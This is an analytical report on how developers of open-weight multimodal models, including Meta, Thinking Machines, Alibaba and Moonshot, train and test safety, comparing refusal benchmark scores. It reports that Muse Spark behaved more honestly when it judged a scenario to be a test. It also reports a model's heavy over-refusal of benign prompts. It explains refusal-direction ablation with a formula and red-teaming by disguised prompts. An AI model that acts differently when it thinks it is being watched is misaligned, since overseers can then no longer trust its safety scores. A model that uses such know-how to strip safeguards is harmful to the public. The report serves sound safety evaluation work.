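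### Muse Spark as a hosted service

Meta first offered Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own website and app, and kept the weights private. The change worried developers who had built on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) credits the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered pre-training data, safety post-training, and guardrails in the surrounding system. Meta tested the model before and after adding these protections and found it within safe margins "given its deployment context". Fortune (2026), citing Meta's results, reported that the model refused 98% of requests on one benchmark about biological weapons. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model is susceptible both to jailbreaks that adapt to its replies and to prompt injection,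 in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of a model carrying out a task.

If Meta measured the 98% with the guardrails on, some of the refusals may have come from the guardrails, which a downloaded copy would not have.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta's own follow-up found early signs that this awareness might change the model's behavior on a small number of alignment tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and Meta went ahead with the release. If a model behaves better when it identifies a scenario as a test, its safety scores will overstate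 how safely it behaves in use. This matters more for open weights, because the developer can't later compare the scores with the model's behavior in use.

Meta also used PropensityBench, which puts a model into realistic high-stakes situations. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes the benchmark as joint work by the university's researchers and Scale AI, a data company. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so this test was not fully independent of Meta.

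### More safety training for Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It accepts text, images, audio and video. According to Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026), Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, an August update of the hosted model, and added safety post-training. Meta's engineers explain in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the extra training should make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

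This is a clear change from Llama, where Meta expected deployers to supply the missing protection. It also responds directly to the difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one. Few developers describe a round of safety training done specifically for an open release.

| | Hosted Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections named | Filtered data, safety post-training, system guardrails | Additional safety post-training |
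| Who can add or remove guardrails | Meta | Anyone who runs the model |
| Risk framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework |
| Outside tester named in the announcement | Apollo Research | None |
| Full evaluation report | Published | Promised at release |

Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), has only five sentences on safety. Meta writes that the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met the release thresholds in its framework. It refers readers to the model card for details. The announcement doesn't explain what the extra training consisted of, whether it used pictures or recordings, or whether it increased over-refusal. Meta's engineers call the result "a top open source choice for safety", but their post doesn't compare it with other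 open models.

The thresholds also cover only the most serious risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it used for the hosted model, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI. The framework for the open release likewise covers "the most severe risks". A model could meet all of these thresholds and still help a user stalk someone from a photograph or encourage self-harm.

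The hosted model's results are not a good substitute. Meta changed the refusals after version 1.2 to make the open model safer on its own, so the open model may well refuse more than the hosted model does with its guardrails off. It may still refuse less than the hosted model does with them on. The most useful experiment would send the same harmful requests, with and without images, to version 1.2 and to Muse Spark Open with all guardrails off. This would show directly what the extra training achieved. Microsoft published this kind of comparison for Phi-3.5-Vision.

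Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta therefore seems to treat safety training as enough protection for some models but not for its strongest.

### What the Muse licence requires

Muse Spark Open has its own licence, which is stricter than Muse Glimmer's. According to Riley, developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. A company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. The Llama 3.2 licence set the threshold at 700 million monthly users, which affected only a handful of Meta's largest rivals. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence bans military and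 critical infrastructure uses, as Llama's use policy did. Neither Riley nor Meta's announcement mentions a European exclusion. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

The revenue rule protects Meta's business and has little to do with safety. The bans on certain uses might deter a company with lawyers, but Meta can't see what people do with the model on their own machines. For now, the model's size is a bigger obstacle to misuse. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, and Meta demonstrated the model on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* already offers compressed copies, including one at roughly four bits per parameter, which would halve the memory needed.

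Anyone with enough computing power can also retrain the model. On the day of the release, Meta's engineers published tools for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning so developers could adapt the model to their own work. People could also use these tools to train away the refusals Meta had added.

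## Thinking Machines Inkling: testing before the weights are released

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The company made it for other people to retrain. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, answers in text, and has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. In its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), the company acknowledges that the model is not the strongest available. It presents Inkling as a good base for customisation, partly because customers can retrain it on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service.

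For a demonstration in the post, staff asked Inkling to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training examples and a test, ran the training through Tinker and loaded the new weights. Someone who has downloaded Inkling could train away its refusals in much the same way, so the company tested both how Inkling responds as published and what it could do without its refusals.

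### Internal tests, outside testers and a worst case

Two weeks after the release, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described the testing of Inkling and of Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter version. The internal tests had three tracks:

- Dangerous knowledge: what the model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about hacking, and whether it can apply that knowledge in realistic settings.
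- General misuse: direct requests for harmful content, and the model's behavior when it can use tools.
- Harmful content across inputs: harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

The third track is the most relevant to a multimodal model. In the earlier example, a tester could ask about the shelf of cleaning products twice in spoken Hindi, once about how to poison a neighbour and once about how to avoid an accident. The pair tests for both harmful answers and over-refusal. The design is also broader than the safety tests Microsoft and Google have described for their open models. Google's prompts for Gemma 3, for example, were all in English.

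In one sentence, the company summarises the results of all three tracks as "in line with other open-weight models". This is not very informative, because open models differ enormously in how well they resist harmful requests, as the company's own figures below show. There are also few open models to compare with on speech.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling, each with its own remit:

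| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's written rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Unlike tests of catastrophic risk, Handshake AI's remit covers ordinary users in distress. According to Thinking Machines Lab's model card, outside testers also held long, open-ended conversations with the model to find problems that a single question would miss, such as emotional dependence on the model or agreement with a user's delusions. None of the four remits deals specifically with pictures or sound.

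The last part was a fine-tuning study of worst-case capability. The company used "refusal-suppressed variants" of the model to estimate what an attacker could get from it after removing the safeguards. It describes the study only in general terms, without saying how far it trained the variants or how they scored.

Fine-tuning is one way to suppress refusals. Another, from research that Thinking Machines Lab cites, needs no training. Researchers found that refusals in several language models depend largely on one direction in the model's internal activations. If $h$ is an activation vector and $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction, they remove that component at each step:

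$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

In a two-dimensional example with $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (0, 1)$, removing the component along $\hat r$ gives $h' = (3, 0)$. Anyone with the weights can make this change, which removes the signal that would have triggered a refusal and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

A worst-case study is therefore a sensible test for an open release. If a variant without refusals still can't help someone build a weapon, it matters less that attackers can remove the refusals. This reasoning doesn't apply to harassment or encouragement of self-harm, because any fluent model can produce either, so protection depends on the refusals.

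### Plain requests and disguised ones

The model card gives scores on two public safety tests. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |

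StrongREJECT has 313 questions that a model should refuse, on subjects such as violence, fraud and illegal goods. Its creators, a group mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to measure how useful a harmful answer would be, because some tricks that get past refusals also make the answers worse. Their grader scores each answer as

$$H = (1 - r) \times \frac{(s - 1) + (c - 1)}{8}$$

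Here $r$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, a vague answer rated 2 on both scores 0.25, and a detailed answer rated 5 on both scores 1. The card's percentages are presumably 100% minus the average score, so Inkling's 98.6% would equal about four fully detailed harmful answers in 313. A model that gives vague answers instead of refusing would lose few points.

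Researchers can also combine the questions with jailbreaks. The card doesn't mention jailbreaks, and scores this high suggest that the company sent the questions without them.

Scale AI's FORTRESS is harder. Experts wrote 500 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime that disguise what the user wants, and each has a harmless counterpart. In an invented example, the harmful prompt asks for a film scene in which a forger teaches an apprentice to copy the security features of a particular passport, and the harmless one asks for a scene in which a border officer explains to a new colleague why forged passports are a problem. Judge models check each answer to a harmful prompt against a short list of prompt-specific yes-or-no questions, so Inkling's score of 78.0% doesn't necessarily mean that it refused 78% of the prompts.

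Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same StrongREJECT score, but their scores on disguised requests differ by 42 points. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the highest StrongREJECT score of the five models but scores well below Inkling on FORTRESS. Nearly every current model has evidently learned to refuse openly harmful questions, so StrongREJECT scores no longer distinguish them. Publishing only this score would make DeepSeek V4 Pro look as safe as Inkling.

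Claude Fable 5 has the best score on disguised requests but by far the worst on harmless ones. Some of its resistance to disguised requests probably comes from treating whole subjects as suspect, which would also block the border officer's scene. Anthropic runs the model on its own servers, where separate filters can also block requests, so the result may not come from training alone.

A model can be cautious without refusing so many benign prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Inkling on both halves of FORTRESS, scoring 82.4% on the adversarial prompts and 98.1% on the benign ones. Thinking Machines Lab's later *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 91.3% and 94.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older and much weaker Anthropic model. From Kimi K2.5 to K2.6, the adversarial score rose by 11.5 points and the benign score fell by only 1.1. All of these models scored at least 90% on the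 benign prompts, so Claude Fable 5 is an exception.

Inkling had the highest adversarial score of the six open models in the first comparison. The newsletter weijinresearch, in *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, concluded that it had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model on FORTRESS. But its 0.4-point lead over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra could easily be chance with 500 prompts. The Inkling-Small comparison two weeks later included another open model, MiniMax M2.7, which scored 86.3% on the adversarial half and 90.1% on the benign half. Inkling is therefore among the better open models on this test, but not the best at resisting disguised requests.

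### Text-only scores for a multimodal model

Both safety tests were published as written prompts. The model card doesn't state what kind of input the company used, but its table suggests that it was text. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra have scores on both tests but none for vision or audio. The company could have turned the prompts into pictures or recordings for Inkling alone, but that would have made the comparison meaningless.

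The card therefore gives safety scores only for text. Thinking Machines Lab writes that it "paid attention to whether safety behavior held consistently" across text, images and sound, but does not say whether it was consistent. The internal test in 17 languages should have shown this. Pan and colleagues found that safety training on one kind of input only partly carries over to others, so Inkling's 78.0% on written prompts could be a poor guide to how it handles the same requests when spoken.

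### What the card omits about training

The card has one sentence on safety training: "We applied mitigations to reduce risks before release." It doesn't specify whether these were supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning or something else, how many examples the company used, or whether any included pictures or sound. It also states that processing of the training data "may include" filtering to improve safety, which leaves unclear whether the company did any. The software developer Willison (2026) called the card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" in *Inkling*.

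There is some indirect evidence that Inkling had safety training. According to weijinresearch, its post-training began with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on answers from other open models, including Kimi K2.5, and most of the computation then went to reinforcement learning. Inkling scored 78.0% on disguised requests, while Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1%. If Inkling's refusals had come only from Kimi K2.5, its score would probably have been closer to that model's. Something else seems to have made it more resistant, possibly deliberate safety training, filtered data or answers from a safer model. A score for Inkling without the mitigations would help distinguish between these explanations.

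The company is more open about the remaining weakness, acknowledging that Inkling has an "occasional tendency to comply with role-play and indirectly framed prompts concerning harmful topics". FORTRESS contains many prompts of this kind, and Inkling's score of 22 points below the maximum suggests that the tendency is somewhat more than occasional. The company's own table contradicts its claim that the weakness is what one would see in "any open-weight model", since the open models' scores range from 36.0% to 78.0%.

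The card for Inkling-Small describes the remaining risk in almost the same words, although the smaller model scored 71.6% on the adversarial half, 6.4 points lower than Inkling. The smaller model is also easier to run privately, because a compressed copy needs about 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 600 for Inkling.

The company advises adding a guard model, such as Llama Guard, to both versions. But Llama Guard doesn't accept audio, so a deployer would have to transcribe spoken requests before checking them.

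### The case for staged release

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company argues that a safe release depends on both the model and the defences around it. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which, as Anthropic reported in April 2026, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Public weights for such a model would help defenders repair their systems, but they would also help attackers find systems that nobody has repaired yet. The company proposes to widen access in stages, choosing at each point the most open option that the evidence supports:

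| Access | Who gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Use through the developer's servers | Selected defenders | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block misuse |
| Inspection of weights and activations | Vetted safety researchers | Study how safeguards fail |
| Monitored use | The public | See what kinds of misuse occur |
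| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Full control for users, with no way back |

A developer can skip some of these stages or stop before releasing the weights. Until it releases them, it can watch how people use the model, keep guardrails running and close accounts. Fine-tuning is riskier than ordinary use because customers can change the model's behavior, but the developer can still see them try. Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning, so it earns money from the intermediate stage it recommends. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a company with no such product would have less reason to delay releasing the weights.

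The post leaves the hardest questions undecided: what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should stop it, and how to measure whether society's defences are ready. The company promised a more detailed framework. Without such rules, outsiders can't tell whether any test result would have counted as a failure.

Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling's weights after concluding that this was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Google and Microsoft had made the same argument for their own models. Thinking Machines was more careful than either in one respect, because it also considered whether harmful abilities could be easier to use in a model that accepts images and sound or is easy to customise. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this kind of comparison, in the case of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for depending on a "moving target",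 and Inkling is now part of the baseline for later models.

The company also hopes to remove dangerous abilities without harming general ones, for example by filtering specialist knowledge out of the training data. It calls this an open question, since a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites outside work on the problem, including how to find hazardous material without discarding large amounts of ordinary science.

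### Inkling 2 Small: hosted first

When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it held back the weights of Inkling-Small, which was still in testing, until 30 July. With the next generation, it let the public use the model while it withheld the weights.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the model on 5 November. Despite its name, it has 594 billion parameters (17 billion active), more than twice as many as Inkling-Small. Customers could immediately use and fine-tune it on Tinker. The company intended to publish the weights the following week under the Apache 2.0 licence, after outside safety tests and red-teaming.

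Outside testers examined the first-generation Inkling before anyone else could use it, whereas the public could use and retrain Inkling 2 Small before the outside tests were complete. The company could still correct or withdraw the model during that time, so a problem found late would do less damage than one found after the weights were released. But a week is a short time to retrain a model if testers find something serious. The company also named the date in advance, which suggests that it expected the tests to confirm its plan.

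Inkling 2 Small needed new tests because it is far more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it scored 31 on the firm's general index, 18 points above Inkling-Small. Its score rose from 5% to 46% on a test of automating office work, and from 34% to 56% on research-level physics. The firm says it would be the highest-scoring open model from outside China if its weights were published. Thinking Machines found that the first Inkling was well below the frontier on sabotage and deception, but that finding can't be assumed to hold for a model with these gains.

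Inkling 2 Small no longer accepts sound, according to PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a Korean developer's comparison of the new model's card with published code and the earlier announcement of Inkling-Small. The new model also has a separate image encoder of 292 million parameters, whereas the first generation fed image patches almost directly into the main network. The company gave no reason for the redesign. Dropping sound removes the risk of spoken attacks. Because the image encoder is new, image tests of the old model are no longer a reliable guide to the new one.

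It isn't clear whether the weights were released on schedule. PyTorchKR found none on Hugging Face on 7 November, before they were due. Later that month, TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a listing for the next model in the family, described that model as "the one a team can download and run itself". This could mean that the larger model's weights were still private, or only that few teams have the hardware to run it.

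Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, the day it announced the model. The weights take up about 20 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single workstation. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes a model of about 26 billion parameters that accepts text and images and runs some of its layers three times. According to TrustList, the model card reports internal safety tests, and the company studied whether people can still monitor the written reasoning of a model that repeats layers.

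A less capable model gives an attacker less help, which is a fair reason to release it sooner. But far more people can run Inkling 2 Mini privately than Inkling 2 Small, and the company had said that ease of access was one of the risks it would weigh.

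## What Alibaba, Moonshot and other developers report about safety training

Thinking Machines Lab described Inkling's safety training in one sentence. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of popular open models, publish much longer technical reports that explain their training stage by stage, but also write very little about safety. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (November 2025) accepts text, images and video and comes in six sizes, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (early 2026) accepts the same inputs and has about a trillion parameters. Both models refuse many harmful requests, so they must have learned to refuse at some point in training.

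### Five questions for each report

The table compares Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) with Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It also includes the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the text-only model that Moonshot developed into K2.5. "Not reported" means only that the developer doesn't mention something, while "ruled out" means the developer's description excludes it.

| Question | Qwen3-VL | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 (text only) |
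|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safety policy? | Not reported, beyond a wish to "uphold ethical principles" in filtering | Not reported; judge models follow "Kimi's internal value criteria" | Partly reported: risk categories "such as violence, fraud, and discrimination" |
| Is there safety data for images? | Not reported; a filter drops examples with "the potential to generate harmful content" | Ruled out for the first supervised stage, which used "only text SFT data"; not reported for later stages | Does not apply |
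| Is there a safety stage in training? | Not reported | Not reported | Reported, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Is there a safety score? | None among the 66 visual tests reported for the largest model | Not reported | Reported: a comparison with three other open models |
| Did outsiders test its safety? | Not reported | Not reported | Moonshot ran the comparison itself |

Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot states that it did no safety training. Moonshot comes closest in its account of K2.5's first round of supervised fine-tuning, which used no images and so can't have included refusals of harmful images. Moonshot left images out because it had found that image examples designed by people made the model worse at applying its visual skills to new tasks.

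Alibaba's only reported safety measure is a filter, a set of fixed rules that removed some examples before supervised fine-tuning. The LLaVA experiments showed that removing harmful examples does not preserve a model's refusals. A filter like this could even remove refusals from the training data, because a rule that matched the harmful question about cleaning products would discard the refusal along with it. Alibaba doesn't describe its rules in enough detail to tell whether this happened.

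Some terms in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* are easy to misread as references to safety. When Alibaba collected web documents for pre-training, it excluded "harmful or low-value categories", but the examples it gives are advertisements, promotional content and clickbait. The report also lists three tests under "alignment", a word AI researchers often use for safety, but these measure how well the model follows complex instructions, holds a conversation and avoids describing things that aren't in the picture.

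### Where the effort goes in Qwen3-VL

Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL in eight main steps.

| Step | Amount of data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of vision and language | 67 billion tokens | Train only the projector, on captions, visual knowledge and text in images |
| Multimodal pre-training | About 1 trillion tokens | Train every parameter on documents, questions about images, science and some video |
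| Long-context pre-training | About 1 trillion tokens | Handle longer videos and tasks with many steps |
| Very long contexts | 100 billion tokens | Handle inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, such as long videos and documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only | Follow instructions across many kinds of task |
| Distillation | Text only, amount not stated | Copy the reasoning of stronger models |
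| Reasoning reinforcement learning | About 30,000 questions | Solve mathematics, coding, logic and visual puzzles |
| General reinforcement learning | Amount not stated | Follow instructions precisely and give answers that people prefer |

The last four steps are post-training, much of which depends on answers that a program can check. For reasoning, Alibaba chose tasks it could verify with fixed rules or by running code. It had an early version of its largest model attempt each picture question 16 times, and removed the questions that the model never got right. It also removed questions that the model in training already answered correctly more than 90% of the time, since these teach it little.

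Alibaba also favored checkable answers earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, where it used an older Qwen model to discard questions that were "not readily verifiable". This is a sensible way to improve a capability dataset, but it would tend to exclude the requests that most need safety judgment. For example, if someone sends a photo of wild mushrooms and asks how to cook them, no program can verify which reply is best.

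General reinforcement learning is the stage where safety training would fit most naturally. Alibaba rewarded answers at this stage using rules, which checked things like format, and judge models, which compared open-ended answers with a reference. The judges rewarded helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style. Alibaba does not list safety among these criteria, although a judge could penalise a harmful answer if the reference were a refusal.

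Alibaba also used this step to correct rare faults, including mixing languages, repetition and bad formatting. Ordinary training fixed these inefficiently because they seldom came up, so the developers collected prompts known to trigger them and penalised the model each time it made the mistake. The technique would also suit harmful answers, which are rare in ordinary use too, and it closely resembles Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi.

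Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), published a month before the Qwen3-VL report, is about a guard model but also describes reinforcement learning for safety on Qwen3-4B, a text model. The researchers used both plain and disguised harmful prompts and generated eight answers to each. They ended up with 13,700 training samples for the version that reasons before answering and 6,700 for the one that doesn't. They measured refusals as well as safety, and checked that the model could still write code and solve mathematics problems. They didn't use Qwen3Guard to grade the result, because a model can learn to exploit the grader it was trained with.

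The larger of these sets is a little under half the size of Qwen3-VL's reasoning set, so Alibaba had the resources to build something similar for images. The company doesn't say whether it used the method on any released model.

### Safety training in Kimi K2, and none reported in K2.5

Moonshot did describe safety training for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. It worked in four steps:

1. People wrote starting prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud.
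2. An attack model disguised each prompt, for example as role-play, a story or an academic discussion.
3. The target model answered.
4. A judge model used a rubric written for the task to decide whether the attack had succeeded, and the attack model could then try again.

The judge's verdict is yes or no, so Moonshot could include safety alongside mathematics and coding in the part of its reinforcement learning that uses checkable rewards. But a model could pass all of these tests by refusing every request, and Moonshot doesn't mention including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Another part of the training rewarded helpfulness, which may have limited over-refusal.

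Moonshot then used a red-teaming program called Promptfoo to compare K2 with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The test combined subjects such as self-harm, child exploitation and chemical weapons with several methods of attack. Each combination had only three prompts, or six if the program supported both English and Chinese. With three prompts, the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the totals are much more informative than the results for any one subject.

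None of this appears in *Kimi K2.5*, even though K2.5 added images and video, which give users new ways to make a harmful request. Moonshot again used judge models to score open-ended answers. It had listed safety among the values this scoring should teach K2, but its list for K2.5 covers helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, the appearance of what the model produces and strict instruction-following. Moonshot gives these as examples, so its internal criteria may still have included safety.

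The report also includes CyberGym, a hacking test that measures whether a model can find known weaknesses in real software from a short description. K2.5 scored 41.3, against 17.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 50.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Moonshot cites this only as evidence of skill in analysing software security. In a safety report, the same score would be a reason to examine what an attacker could do with the model.

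How much to infer from Moonshot's silence depends on what one already believes about the developer. As an illustration, suppose that half of all developers do safety training, that 40% of those leave it out of their reports, and that developers who do none are always silent. The probability that a silent developer did some is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

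A starting probability of 0.9 might be more reasonable for a developer that had reported safety training on its previous model, which gives a result of about 0.78. These figures are invented, but the case that a developer did safety work without reporting it is clearly stronger for Moonshot than for a developer with no such record.

### Kimi K3 and other recent releases

Moonshot's next-generation model, Kimi K3, is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Moonshot first offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. In the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the weights by 27 July and further details of training and testing in a technical report. The abstract of that report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes post-training as reinforcement learning "across general, agentic, and coding domains". That description doesn't mention safety,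 though "general" could include it.

In its own card for K3, NVIDIA lists the sources and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed" and notes that Moonshot's card does not disclose them. NVIDIA's card doesn't show whether the data included safety examples.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written before the planned release of K3's weights, describes a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The hosted model was already public, so the institutes would not have needed Moonshot's help. They tested what K3 could do in cyberattack and defence, not whether it refuses harmful requests about pictures.

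An independent audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), came closer to testing refusals. It examined jailbreaks, dual-use knowledge and how well the model's refusals matched the risk, among other subjects. The audit compared two versions of K3. Moonshot hosted one with reasoning on and a content filter running. Another company hosted the other from the official weights, with reasoning off and no filter, which is closer to what a person gets from a download. Because the versions differ in both reasoning and filtering, comparing them cannot show how much safety comes from the filter. Testing a third version, with reasoning on and no filter, would separate the two effects.

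Alibaba has kept at least one of its newer multimodal models on its own servers. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that handles text, images, sound and video. Alibaba sells access to it through an API. The model can copy a voice from a sample the user provides, which could be used to impersonate someone, and hosting the model lets Alibaba watch for that.

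At the other extreme, the research institute Ai2 published Molmo 2's training data as well as its weights. Paid annotators recruited through Prolific helped create that data, according to *Molmo2* (2026). Outsiders could search the examples for refusals, count how many involve pictures and read what the model learned to say, much as Zong and colleagues searched LLaVA's data for harmful examples.

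### How a model can refuse without a reported safety stage

Models don't learn to refuse simply by becoming more useful. An early text model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the harmful XSTest questions in Microsoft's tests, whereas Kimi K2.5 has a nearly perfect score on StrongREJECT. The 8-billion-parameter Thinking version of Qwen3-VL must have learned to refuse before SafeGRPO training, because it already refused about a fifth of MOSSBench's harmless requests.

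Qwen3-VL may have kept some refusals from the Qwen3 text models that Alibaba started from. But Alibaba then trained every parameter on about 2.1 trillion tokens, while LLaVA-1.5's second training stage weakened Vicuna's refusals with only about 665,000 examples. Alibaba mixed in text to protect the model's language skills, and reports that Qwen3-VL matches or beats similar text models on many language tests. These results don't show that refusals survived, because Llama 2 Chat lost many of its refusals after vision training even though it kept its language skills.

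K2.5 is even less likely to have inherited refusals through its weights. Moonshot started its joint training on text and images from a version of K2 near the end of pre-training, before K2's safety training, so those weights contained few learned refusals.

K2.5 more likely learned to refuse harmful requests by copying other models' answers. Moonshot used K2, K2 Thinking (a reasoning version of K2) and several private models to write the answers for K2.5's supervised fine-tuning. If the prompts included harmful requests, K2 would have refused many of them, and K2.5 would have learned to reproduce those refusals. Moonshot could have done this without a separate safety stage, and even without thinking of the examples as safety data.

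Qwen3-VL could have copied refusals during distillation. For its smaller models, Alibaba first used answers from stronger models. It then had the smaller model write its own answers and adjusted its word probabilities towards the stronger model's, as in the self-distillation experiment. Written out, the measure of difference is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the stronger model's probability for option $i$ and $q_i$ is the smaller model's. Suppose a harmful request leaves two options, to refuse or to comply. The stronger model refuses with probability 0.9 and the smaller one with probability 0.3, so

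$$D = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79$$

If training raises the smaller model's probability of refusing to 0.8, the difference falls to about 0.04. The smaller model is then much more likely to refuse, even though nobody labelled either option as safe or harmful.

A smaller model that learns refusals by copying a stronger one also copies its needless refusals, and it learns nothing about requests that were not among the prompts. Both companies describe using only text for this copying. Moonshot found that text examples were enough to bring out K2.5's visual skills, probably because the model had already learned from text and images together. Refusals learned from text might also carry over to requests with images, but Moonshot reports no test of this. It did test whether capabilities carry over from images to text, and found that reinforcement learning on images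 raised scores on three text tests by about two points each. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on another open model, text-only safety training removed at most about a third of the harmful answers to requests with images.

The third possibility is that the companies did safety work but left it out of their reports. That work could have been small. VLGuard made up 0.3% of LLaVA-1.5's training data and nearly eliminated harmful answers on VLGuard's own tests. The same share of Qwen3-VL's supervised data would be about 3,600 examples, few enough to go unmentioned in a long report on other subjects.

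Chinese law gives both companies a reason to do safety training. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public there to keep prohibited content out of their services, and Alibaba and Moonshot both run such services. But a company can meet this duty with a filter around the model, and Agarwal's audit lists one on Moonshot's hosted K3. Such a filter is not part of the weights that people download. Some of the prohibited content is also political, so a model trained to avoid it might refuse to discuss a protest but still explain how to forge a passport.

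Outsiders could narrow down these explanations by comparing a model's refusals with those of its likely teacher. If K2.5 wrongly refused the same harmless questions as K2, in similar words, copying would be the likely cause. Refusals based on pictures, which a text model cannot see, would instead suggest safety training with images, or at least good transfer from text.

### Independent image tests

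Independent tests with images give only weak evidence that models do clearly worse when their developers report little or no safety training, so a developer that reports none may still have done some. In the Apertus comparison on MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3-VL-8B did only four points worse than Gemma 4 12B, and Molmo2-8B seven points worse, although Google reports safety training for Gemma and Alibaba reports only a filter for Qwen. Gemma 4 is also the largest of the three, which may account for some of the difference.

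These scores can't show how much safety training Qwen3-VL had. LLaVA-1.5, which had no safety training for images, got a similar score on the same test in the SPA-VL study. That study graded the answers differently, however, and scores can be compared reliably only within a single study.

Results are similar for requests that combine several kinds of input. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, an open predecessor of Qwen3.5-Omni, was the safest open model in Pan and colleagues' tests.

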